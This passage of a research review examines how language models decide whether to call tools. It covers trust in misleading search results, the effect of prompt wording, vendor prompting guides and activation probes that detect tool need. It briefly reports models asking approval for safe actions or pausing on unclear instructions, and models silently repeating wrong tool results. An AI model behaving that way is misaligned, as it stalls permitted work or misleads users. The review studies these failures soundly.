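Models should use correct results, but they also need to recognize misleading ones, so developers can't just tell them to believe every tool. A search for a library's current version might return an outdated page from the spring that lists version 4.2, a page about another library with a similar name, or a page with a mistake. A model that believed any of these would give a wrong answer and cite a source for it.

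Xu and colleagues tested something close to full deference by lowering their threshold until the model trusted all its code, and accuracy fell significantly. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that persistently misleading tool results can make an agent perform worse than one that gets no feedback from its tools.

Whether a model should defer to its tools also depends on how well it uses them. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compares the answers models gave from memory with those they gave using only tools. For GPT-4o, only the tool answer was right on 7.2% of the questions and only the memory answer on 2.7%, so siding with the tool in every conflict would make it more accurate. For an 8B Llama model tuned for tool use, the figures were 1.2% and 38.1%, so the same policy would make it far less accurate. Many of the Llama model's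 wrong tool answers probably came from badly written calls, since it had to operate the tools itself.

A result can also be accurate and still not answer the question. In one case from *AgentAbstain*, agents had to check records that contained a contradiction about location. Some models called a verification tool that checked only timestamps, and took its positive result to confirm everything. None of the eleven models worked out that the locations were impossible.

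A model may repeat a wrong search result even when it contradicts a well-established fact. All 14 models tested by Yang and colleagues could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, when given altered search results. The models were less likely to repeat absurd answers, but when the altered results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they still repeated it in 12.6% of cases.

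### What a well-calibrated response would be

When a model's own answer and a tool's result disagree, the model should weigh how reliable each is on that particular question. Write *m* for the chance that the model's own answer is right and *r* for the chance that the tool's result is right. If their errors are independent, the odds that the tool is right and the model wrong, as opposed to the reverse, are:

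r × (1 − m) to m × (1 − r)

Suppose the model gets a multiplication right 80% of the time and a calculator is right 99% of the time, allowing for typing mistakes in the call. When they disagree, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of the calculator. For the Laika question, if the model is right 99% of the time and a search result 95%, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the model's memory. If the figures are 94% and 95%, the odds are nearly even, and the model should look for more evidence before it answers.

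The library question is like the multiplication, because a model whose training ended before September has little reason to trust its memory of a version number. It should therefore accept a recent page from the maintainers that gives 5.0. A page from the spring deserves much less trust, since it would be out of date in the same way as the model's memory. The errors aren't independent in that case either, so agreement between the page and the model is weak evidence that the version number is current.

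Varlamov and colleagues set out the right response for each combination of correct and wrong sources. The percentages show how often their four instruction-tuned models gave the tool's answer in the three cases where it mattered, or kept their own:

| | Tool's result is right | Tool's result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's memory is right** | Give the answer | Keep the answer from memory (models did so in 6.5–17.1% of cases) |
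| **Model's memory is wrong** | Follow the tool (86.0–93.1%) | Reject both, point out the conflict and don't answer (models repeated the tool's wrong answer in 78.4–86.0%) |

A model can't tell which of these cases it is in, so it has to estimate *m* and *r* from clues such as the date of a page, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether a number is a plausible size. These clues may not be enough. Wang and Vemuri estimated that four standard signals, including the prediction program's own confidence, could recover at most about a third of the accuracy gained by choosing perfectly between the available sources. Their 7B agent made only one call in 83% of cases, and it never requested an available score meant to flag likely errors.

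Checking a tool's answer is often better than just choosing whether to trust it. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool use. Across six models, this reduced the acceptance of wrong calculations from 40% to 30% and of wrong search results from 75% to 70%, without lowering accuracy when results were correct. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge worked slightly better against wrong search results, but it lowered accuracy with correct ones from 94% to 91%. The check also needs to be independent. Yang and colleagues' faulty code tool distorted every number for a given problem by the same factor, so running the same code again would have returned the same wrong answer.

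If the conflict remains, the model should tell the user about it. In Varlamov and colleagues' study, two annotators generally preferred answers that disclosed a disagreement to answers that silently picked a side. Models rarely disclose disagreements. The annotators read 120 responses in which a model had received a wrong result, and none of the responses mentioned the disagreement. In Yang and colleagues' search and calculation tests, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong result included a warning, and about two-thirds of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

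## How much does the wording of the prompt change tool use?

Rewording a question without mentioning tools can change how often a model calls a tool by anywhere from zero to almost 100 percentage points. Instructions about tools can also have large effects, but they tend to raise or lower necessary and unnecessary calls together.

### Five ways to ask the same question

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who wrote the molecule questions described earlier, wanted to know whether comparisons between models depend less on wording when the models have tools. They predicted that tools would halve the effect of wording. Besides molecules, their questions covered graphs (networks of points joined by lines), musical scores, financial tables and mathematics. They asked every question in five ways.

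The molecule, graph and music questions are multiple choice. Their five wordings differ in layout, such as whether the question comes before or after the molecule, and in how they ask for the answer. One ends with "Answer with the letter of the correct option only", another with "Reply with a single letter", and a third with "Respond with only the option letter". All five wordings follow the same description of the tools. A model calls a tool by writing a line such as `CALL ring_count()`, and the harness adds the result as a new line.

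The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's call rate under the wording that produced the most calls and its rate under the one that produced the fewest:

| Model | Molecules | Graphs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 10 | 34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 99 | 98 |
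| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 69 | 48 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26 | 6 | 24 |

One wording accounts for most of Qwen2.5-72B's gap. The model called a tool on at most 3% of the questions that ended with "Respond with only the option letter", and on at least 61% under each of the other wordings. One of those, "Answer with the letter of the correct option only", rules out a tool call just as clearly if taken literally, since a call is also text, but the model usually made one. When the researchers replaced all the endings with the same sentence, it called a tool every time.

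The same replacement cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap on graphs from 69 points to 9, but it made little difference for Qwen3-8B or Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The wordings that produced the most calls also differed from model to model, so a developer can't assume that a wording that is safe on one model will work on another. Notation also affected tool use, with Qwen3-8B calling tools about a third less often when a question gave a molecule's systematic chemical name instead of a short code for its structure.

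The larger Qwen3 models called tools consistently, but size alone can't explain this. Qwen2.5-72B, which is from an older generation, was the largest model in the study and had the widest gaps.

A model's average call rate can also change little between wordings even when its decisions on many individual items change. Mistral-Small-24B's average call rate on graphs changed by only 6 points, but on 38% of the items it called a tool under some wordings and not under others. These switches mostly cancelled out in the average.

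These gaps depend partly on the plain-text format for calls. With the call formats they were trained on, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, like Qwen3-8B, called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. Most commercial products use such formats, so the most extreme figures may not carry over to them. But even with these formats, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on financial tables ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording, and Qwen3-8B's on mathematics ranged from 24% to 84%. In both subjects the tools return only intermediate values, which the model has to combine.

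### How wording can change which model looks better

A model's accuracy under a given wording depends on how often it calls the tool. Write *c* for the call rate, *a*₁ for the accuracy on questions where the model makes a call and *a*₀ for the accuracy on the rest. Then:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose two models are both right 98% of the time when they call a tool and 50% of the time when they don't. The first model calls it on 95% of questions under one wording and 60% under another, so its accuracy drops from 96% to 79%. The second model calls it on 80% of questions under both wordings and scores 88%. The first model leads by 7 points under one wording and trails by 10 under the other, although the two are equally accurate with the tool and without it.

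Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared six models in 15 pairs and found reversals of this kind, where one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 under another. With tools, four pairs reversed on molecules, four on music and two on mathematics, while no pairs reversed without tools. Contrary to their prediction, tools made the comparisons less stable, even though they raised accuracy on molecules.

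To find out whether tool calls were responsible for the variation across wordings, the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt, so no model had to call the tool. The difference in accuracy between two models on molecules then typically varied by only 2 points across the wordings, compared with 17 points when the models had to make the call. All the models could use the result, but whether they obtained it varied.

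The practical effect was small on average. Someone who picked the best model under one wording and then used it under the others lost about 3 points of accuracy on music and less than 1 point elsewhere. The main concern is models whose call rates vary most across wordings.

Wording that produces more tool calls doesn't always improve results. On the financial tables, most models did worse with tools than when they reasoned in writing without them. Phi-4, for example, fell from 75% to 57%.

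### Telling models to use tools more or less

Sun and colleagues tested instructions that do mention tools. Their benchmark has 2,250 one-step tasks at three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks include 20 + 20 and naming the capital of France. Hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented entities, which no model can answer from memory. Six open models received the tasks with one of five instructions, which made tool use mandatory, gave no guidance on when to use tools, limited them to when they were necessary, described them as expensive and to be used sparingly, or prohibited them.

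With no instruction about when to use tools, the models made roughly 2,100 to 4,400 calls on the 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone. The table shows how three of the instructions changed this, averaged over the six models:

| Instruction | Calls per easy task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
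| "expensive, use sparingly" | −0.55 | −0.35 | −6.3 points | −11.1 points |
| "do not use any tools" | −0.72 | −0.69 | −18.1 points | −41.4 points |

The mildest instruction, to use tools only if necessary, had almost no effect, even though it describes exactly what a developer wants. The instruction to use tools sparingly clearly reduced calls, but it also did so on hard tasks, where each call matters more. At the rates in the table, making one fewer call per task would lower accuracy by about 11 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones.

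Calls fell on both easy and hard tasks, so the instruction mainly raised the models' threshold for calling a tool and did little to help them tell which tasks needed one. Accuracy also fell somewhat on easy tasks because the models couldn't always solve them without tools. On their own, the six models solved 69% of the easy tasks on average, and Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37%.

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When told to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B more than halved its calls, from 2,211 to 1,020, and lost 16 points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B cut its calls by only a fifth and lost less than 1 point. Both Llama models became 1 to 2 points more accurate, so at least some of the calls they dropped had been useless or harmful.

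Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped some of them. When Qwen3-14B combined this step with the instruction to use tools sparingly, it made 1,034 calls, almost the same number as before, but lost 8 points instead of 16. The prompt therefore improved the model's choice of calls, though the model also wrote more text. The Llama models did much worse with the same step. They wrote that they intended to call a tool but never produced a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

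### When "mandatory" helps

A developer whose model skips tools will usually try stronger wording. Sun and colleagues' clearest evidence on this comes from 450 tasks with three steps each, in which the result of one step feeds into the next. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the total number of calls in brackets:

| Model | No instruction on when to use tools | "tool use is mandatory" | "expensive, use sparingly" |
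|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.2% (1,180) | 28.8% (1,438) | 41.3% (397) |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.1% (1,719) | 76.1% (2,002) | 83.6% (83) |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% (1,503) | 88.0% (1,787) | 74.4% (496) |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.9% (1,634) | 89.4% (1,797) | 87.6% (832) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% (1,005) | 42.4% (1,288) | 41.3% (595) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4% (985) | 77.8% (1,243) | 67.6% (347) |

Llama-3.3-70B is the best example of underuse that a prompt can reduce. With no special instruction, it made fewer tool calls than the 1,350 steps in the tasks. A prompt with the word "mandatory" led it to make 258 more calls and raised its accuracy by 15 points. Qwen3-4B already made more calls than there were steps, and the same instruction made it less accurate. Stronger wording therefore worked best for a large model that called too little, but underuse alone doesn't predict the effect. Llama-3.1-8B also called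 too little, and its extra calls raised its accuracy by only 2 points.

Qwen3-1.7B did better when told that tools were mandatory but, oddly, much better still when told to use them sparingly, which suggests that many of its tool calls were going wrong.

Telling a model that tool use is mandatory doesn't always increase its tool calls. The researchers also gave Qwen3-4B a real search task, answering 250 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require facts from two documents. The model made 802 searches with no special instruction and 367 when told that tool use was mandatory. Its accuracy was 26% both times. It may have treated one or two searches per question as enough to satisfy the instruction. On another set of 250 questions, the model still made 170 searches after being told not to use any tools.

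### From "You MUST" to "Use this tool when"

Developers often used emphatic wording in prompts for earlier Claude models because those models called tools too rarely. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same wording can make them call tools too often. Anthropic advises developers to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

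Both versions can name the same condition after "when", so the capitals and the word "MUST" add no information about which tasks need the tool. They can do little except lower the model's threshold for calling it. That helps a model whose threshold is too high but harms one whose threshold is already about right. Anthropic doesn't give call rates for the two versions, so the size of the effect on these models is unknown.

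For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suggests replacing blanket defaults such as "Default to using [tool]" with an instruction to use the tool when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem. It warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many calls. If the model still does too much, developers can lower the effort setting.

The user's wording also matters. According to Anthropic, when a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude sometimes only suggests them, even if the user wanted it to edit the file. "Change this function to improve its performance" clearly asks for an edit. A model that only makes suggestions in response to the first request may be reading it literally rather than underusing its tools.

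Anthropic suggests a different kind of prompt for Fable 5.1, which searches less than its predecessor at low effort. The prompt tells the model to search before answering when a question centres on a name that it doesn't confidently recognise, or that it knows from a fast-moving area such as developer tools. It explains that partial knowledge makes an outdated answer sound authoritative, and that "familiarity is not a reason to skip the search". It also tells the model to include the name in at least one query exactly as the user wrote it.

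This wording describes a particular misjudgement. In the library example, a model may skip the search because it remembers version 4.2. "You MUST search" would make a search more likely, but also for a question about what a version number's first digit means. The Fable 5.1 text gives the model a way to tell the two questions apart, because the current version changes and the meaning of the digit doesn't. The text could therefore improve discrimination as well as lower the threshold, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

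Telling a model about its situation can also affect whether it acts. Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step instead of carrying it out. To fix this, Anthropic suggests a prompt several paragraphs long that includes an instruction to do any promised work immediately with tool calls. Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the opening sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching.

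Anthropic still uses emphatic wording in some cases. The same guide that advises softer language for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 includes a sample coding instruction that the model "MUST read the file before answering" if the user refers to a specific file. This rule has almost no exceptions because a model can't know what is in a private file without opening it, so a low threshold for opening files does little harm.

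For children's medicine doses, Anthropic supplies several versions of an instruction and asks developers to copy the one for their model exactly. Claude should use web search to find the product's label and take the dose from it. If it can't search or can't find the label, it shouldn't give a number from memory. Anthropic accepts the delay and cost of the extra searches, which is sensible by the decision rule because a wrong dose can do serious harm.

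### OpenAI's rules for judgement calls

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly advises developers to keep words such as ALWAYS, NEVER and must for true invariants, such as safety rules and required output fields. It recommends decision rules for matters of judgement, which usually include whether to search or use a tool.

OpenAI's sample rule for ordinary questions starts with one broad search. The model should search again only in cases such as when the results don't answer the main question, a required fact is missing, or the user asked for a comprehensive list. It should not search again just to improve its phrasing or add examples. OpenAI pairs such limits with a reminder that making fewer tool calls should not take priority over correctness.

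OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, which is earlier, handles the same trade-off more bluntly. One of its sample prompts sets "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls" and favours a quick answer "even if it might not be fully correct". OpenAI explains that the second clause makes it easier for the model to stop early. Under the decision rule, the clause implies that an error matters less than the model would otherwise assume, so fewer calls are worth making. The guide also addresses the opposite problem, with advice on making the model more persistent in calling tools.

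OpenAI now recommends shorter prompts too, in *Using GPT-5.6*. The guide reports that, in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. It also recommends stating each instruction once, because repeating "ask first", for example, can make the model request approval for safe actions that the user already expects. OpenAI describes the leaner prompts as having fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions, and it doesn't report how often the models called tools, so the results don't show that removing emphasis improves tool use.

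With newer models, the wording that matters may be in files other than the developer's prompt. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to instructions in other files it reads, including skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of work) and `AGENTS.md` (a file of guidance for coding agents). An unclear or conflicting line in one of these files can make the model pause or stop early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking them and suggests having the model name and quote any skill instruction that caused it to pause.

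Both companies also write separate advice for individual models. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI replaced its general page of prompting guidance with guides to particular models, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). This fits Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that the same change of wording affects different models differently. A prompt that worked well on one model needs retesting when a developer switches to another.

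### Measured effects of extra instructions

OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 recommends three reminders for agents: to keep going until they have solved the problem, to use their tools instead of guessing, and to plan between calls. The Prompt Index's *Mastering GPT-4.1* gives a shortened version of the second, which tells a model to use its tools and "do NOT guess" when it is unsure about a file's content.

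OpenAI found that the three reminders together turned the model from a chatbot into a much more "eager" agent. Because this result covers all three, it doesn't show how much of the change came from the reminder about tools. The guide also reports that the model solved 2% more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software test, when developers passed tool definitions through the dedicated field in OpenAI's interface instead of pasting them into the prompt.

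Anthropic's 2025 tests of its "think" tool separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions for using it. According to the definition quoted by Willison (2025) in *The "think" tool*, the tool takes a thought as input and adds it to a log. It fetches no new information and changes nothing else, so any benefit must come from what the model writes when it calls the tool.

Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service tasks. In the airline tasks, where the model must apply detailed rules, it solved 57% on a single attempt with the tool and a set of instructions, compared with 37% with neither. Anthropic's fuller table has slightly different figures: 33% with neither, 40% with the tool alone and 58% with both. By those figures, the tool added 7 points and the instructions added another 18.

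The instructions told Claude to use the tool before acting, for example to list the rules that applied to a request, and gave examples of how to reason about such cases. They may have helped by making Claude call the tool more often or by improving what it wrote in each call, but the scores can't separate these effects. In the retail tasks, the tool raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2% without such instructions, so whether they are needed also depends on the task.

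### The tool's own description

A developer can also change tool use by editing the tool's description and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski wrote three descriptions of the same molecule tools and measured how often three models called them, averaged over the five wordings of the questions:

| Model | First description | Second description | Third description |
|---|---|---|---|
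| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 97% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 50% | 94% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 100% | 98% |

The second description nearly doubled Phi-4's call rate and made all three models much less sensitive to the wording of the question. Qwen3-8B's gap between wordings fell from 43 points to 7, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 22 points to zero. On graphs, the second description again produced the most calls from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, while Llama-3.1-8B responded equally well to the second and third.

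The placement of the description also affects tool use. When the researchers moved it from the user's message to the system prompt, Qwen3-8B called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. But the same move widened Llama-3.1-8B's gap between wordings from 22 points to 52.

Wording also affects which tool a model chooses when it has several. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (2025) that editing only a tool's description can greatly change how often models select it. Adding a new tool may therefore lead a model to use an existing one less, just because of how the new tool is described.

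For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends putting most guidance about a tool in its description, including what it does, when to use it, what inputs it needs and which errors are common. The system prompt should cover only guidance that applies to several tools or changes how the agent works overall. Anthropic asks for descriptions of at least three or four sentences per tool, while OpenAI advises keeping them concise and precise for GPT-5.6. Neither company has published call rates for longer and shorter descriptions of the same tool.

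## Why would a model skip a tool that it needs?

A model may skip a tool that it needs because it overestimates what it knows, because it registers the need but doesn't act on it, because its training has made it less likely to call tools, or because other instructions discourage the call. More than one cause can affect the same answer. The second cause has the most detailed evidence, but that evidence comes only from open models of up to 70 billion parameters, most of them much smaller.

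### Overconfidence

Current models still often guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The figures come from a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as:

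rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate isn't the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that has Astra's rate and gets 75% of the questions right would be wrong on about 15% of all questions. Of its answers that are either right or wrong, about 84% would be right. That is below the 90% threshold for searching in the earlier worked example, so on average this model should search before answering such questions.

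Model size alone doesn't explain guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort guessed only 4% of the time, and the small model LFM3-1.7B guessed 8% of the time. The rate can also change quickly between releases. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

But this test doesn't measure tool calls. A model that guesses when its only alternative is to admit ignorance may still search when it has a search engine. The test also can't detect the error in the library example, where the model's answer was right in the spring but is now out of date. To connect guessing with underuse, researchers would have to repeat the questions with a search tool available and check whether the model skips the search on the ones where it had guessed.

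Overconfidence can also misdirect a search the model does make. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol. A model that misreads the abbreviation as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

There is some direct evidence that misjudgement leads to skipped calls. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 skipped the tool on problems they could rarely solve. Zeng and colleagues think this happened because the models misjudged these problems as solved, but the researchers inferred this from the missing calls. A model's stated confidence may not help much either. When Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, it gave the same score on at least 40% of the tasks.

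### A probe for need and a probe for action

Cheng and colleagues looked inside the models to find out whether they register the need for a tool even when they don't call it. As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

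p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To train the necessity probe, the researchers used the ten-run test to label each question as needing the tool or not. They adjusted the weights on 70% of the questions so that *p* was high where the model needed the tool and low where it didn't, then tested the probe on the other 30%. Testing on new questions is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit the 572 TruthfulQA training questions almost perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for other questions. The action probe works the same way, except that its labels record whether the model went on to call the tool. The researchers trained a separate pair of probes for every layer and for each of the last 20 tokens of the question.

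They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of questions that the necessity probe correctly classes as needing and not needing the tool. FP and FN are the numbers that it wrongly classes as needing and not needing it. The MCC is 1 for a perfect probe and about 0 for one that does no better than chance. Accuracy would be misleading here because Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 14% of the problems, so a probe that classed every problem as not needing it would be 86% accurate. If half of the questions need the tool and a probe is right about 70% of each half, its MCC is 0.4.

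On arithmetic, the necessity probes scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers for most of the models. The models' own behaviour was a much weaker indicator of need. By the same study's counts, their calculator calls had an MCC of only −0.07 to 0.22, and their replies when asked directly whether they needed a tool scored 0.07 to 0.23.

The results on TruthfulQA were weaker. Scores above 0.4 appeared in much smaller regions, mainly in the Llama models and close to the end of the question. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a long sum looks hard, while the wording of a factual question gives little sign of how hard it is. The action probes did well on both tasks.

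### What the near-right angle means

A probe's weights also define a direction, and moving an activation in that direction raises the probe's score. If a model based its tool calls on the need it registers, the necessity and action directions should point roughly the same way. Cheng and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

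In the two Qwen models, the necessity and action directions partly aligned on arithmetic in the middle layers. They became nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model computes whether its next token will open a call. Moving an activation along the necessity direction there barely changes the action score. In Llama-3.1-70B, the similarities in the final layer were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, so the near-perpendicular directions aren't limited to very small models.

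The angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. That model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, positive or negative. The models' tool calls were also only weakly related to need, so a probe trained to predict calls and one trained to predict need would probably point in different directions anyway. The alignment in the middle layers disappears before the output, which is more informative than the angle.

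The action direction affects whether a model calls a tool. When the researchers pushed activations along it, both models they tested made every needed call they had skipped on the arithmetic problems. On TruthfulQA, the same change led Llama-3.1-8B to make 98% of the calls it had skipped and Qwen3-8B to make 66%.

### How many errors arise after the need registers

Cheng and colleagues then traced each question through three stages: whether the model needed the tool, whether the necessity probe detected that need in the last layer, and whether the model called the tool. The error is in recognition if the probe is wrong and the model acts in line with it, and between recognition and action if the probe is right and the model acts against it. They report that most mismatches in each of the two models they traced arose between recognition and action, but they give no exact share.

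Another of their experiments makes it possible to calculate a minimum. Software forced a call when the probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise, so the remaining mismatches were the probe's own errors. Recognition errors can't be more numerous than that. If the same probe served in both analyses, the rest of the original mismatches must have arisen after recognition:

| Model and task | Original mismatch | Mismatch when the probe decides | Minimum share arising after recognition | Mismatch if the model never called |
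|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% | 28% |

The minimum is well over half for arithmetic but below half for TruthfulQA, so these figures don't confirm the claim for factual questions. The last column, which covers all the questions and not just the held-out test set, shows that Qwen3-8B could have gotten part of its improvement by never calling the tool.

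The highest figure is also weak evidence about underuse, because 92% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were needless calls. Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic results are more relevant, since 78% of the mismatches were skipped calls. Even if every error by the probe had been a missed need, about half of those skipped calls would still have occurred after the model recognized that it needed the tool.

Many mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so the activations clearly indicated one choice and the model did the opposite.

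### Reading the need before the reply starts

Sun and colleagues found a similar signal in six models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B. For each model, they used their one-attempt test of need to label 900 training tasks. Their probe takes as input the last token's activations from every layer, a total of 59,392 numbers for the smallest model and 663,552 for the largest.

On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a task needing the tool gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The signal was also strong in the two Llama models, which almost stopped making valid calls when the prompt asked them to reason about tools first.

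The researchers used the probe to build a method called Probe&Prefill. Before the model replies, software compares the probe's output with a threshold and, depending on the result, starts the reply with either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a sentence stating that the model can solve the task directly. The model writes the rest and can still go against the opening sentence.

With the threshold at 0.5, the gate cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 79.5% to 69.7% and Llama-3.3-70B rising from 83.1% to 88.3%. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence.

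These savings mostly reflect overuse, but one result hints at underuse too. With a threshold of 0.1, Qwen3-4B made 5% more calls than it did by default, and its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.1%. The model had probably been skipping some calls it needed.

Comparing different signals better supports the idea that models register more than they act on. The researchers used several signals to control the same gate in Qwen3-4B, at about 0.76 calls per task. Accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% when the model was asked whether it could manage alone, and 85.6% with the model's probability of starting a call. So the activations held information about need that the model's first token didn't reflect.

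Factual questions were harder for the probe, as Cheng and colleagues also found. On six sets of search questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, and retraining it on each set gave 0.64 to 0.84.

### A detector built from a few neurons

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer numbers in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. They tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: four Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model answered every prompt eight times. The researchers trained and tested their detectors of missed and needless calls only on prompts where the model chose correctly all eight times or incorrectly all eight times.

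A neuron here is a single unit in a layer that makes a small contribution to the layer's output. The researchers took the 3% of neurons with the largest contributions on failed prompts and the 3% with the largest on successful ones. They then trained a probe on this set with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The resulting detectors used 10 to 110 neurons for missed calls and 21 to 107 for needless ones. In a separate search for the smallest possible detector, one or two neurons were enough for missed calls.

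The gate reads both detectors at the last token of the prompt. If the first predicts a needless tool call, the software adds a correction to the activations to discourage calling. If only the second predicts a missed call, it adds one to encourage calling. If neither detector passes its threshold, the software changes nothing. Each correction is the average difference between the selected neurons' contributions on successful and failed prompts. The software applies it at the last prompt token and the first five tokens of the reply.

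Across the six models, the rate of needless calls fell from 0.131 to 0.026, and the rate of correct calls on prompts that required a tool rose from 0.689 to 0.831. Half of the gain in correct calls came from Gemma, which went from 0.078 to 0.508. The other five models gained about 8 points on average. A correct call here means the right tool with the required argument fields, so the figures don't show how many final answers improved.

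The gate's choice of which prompts to correct and its choice of which direction to push both contributed. By default, Qwen3-4B made correct calls on 75.6% of the prompts that required a tool, and with the gate it did so on 91.1%. The rate was 71.1% when the researchers shuffled which prompts received a correction, and 80.0% when they kept the right prompts but pushed in random directions. The random push still removed most of the needless calls, so stopping a call seems easier than producing a correct one.

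The near-perfect detection of missed calls is less surprising given that every prompt in that part of the data required a tool, so the detector only had to predict whether the model would call one. That makes it closer to an action probe than to a necessity probe. Leaving out prompts with mixed results also makes detection easier, which matters because skipped calls can vary from run to run, as Bronder found with Qwen3-32B.

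### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Researchers supply the labels and fit the probe's weights, so its success shows only that a classifier can extract the information. On arithmetic, that information might be little more than the length of the sum, which a model encodes just by reading it. A probe could then predict errors well even if the model had no estimate of its own ability.

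Some of Ke and colleagues' results support this objection. Detectors built from random neurons worked about as well as those built from the selected ones, differing in AUROC by at most 0.011. Intervening directly on the neurons the probe weighted most had no more effect than the control interventions. Cheng and colleagues also call their own evidence on necessity correlational, because they steered the models only along the action direction.

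As a partial reply, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B to separate the benchmark's easy tasks from its hard ones, regardless of whether the model had failed them. At about 0.46 calls per task, the gate reached 84.8% accuracy with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. The original probe therefore seems to detect more than difficulty, but it was also trained on more tasks (900 versus 600). The researchers don't claim to have ruled out surface cues.

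The objection weakens the idea of a gap between recognition and action less than it first seems, because that idea already holds that the model fails to use the information. But it does cast doubt on the word "know". If the probe detects only the length of a sum, the model hasn't recognised its own limits, and a gate built on that probe will fail when a short question is hard. To help settle the matter, researchers could push activations along the necessity direction in the middle layers, without changing the question, and check whether the model calls the tool more often.

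### Habits from training

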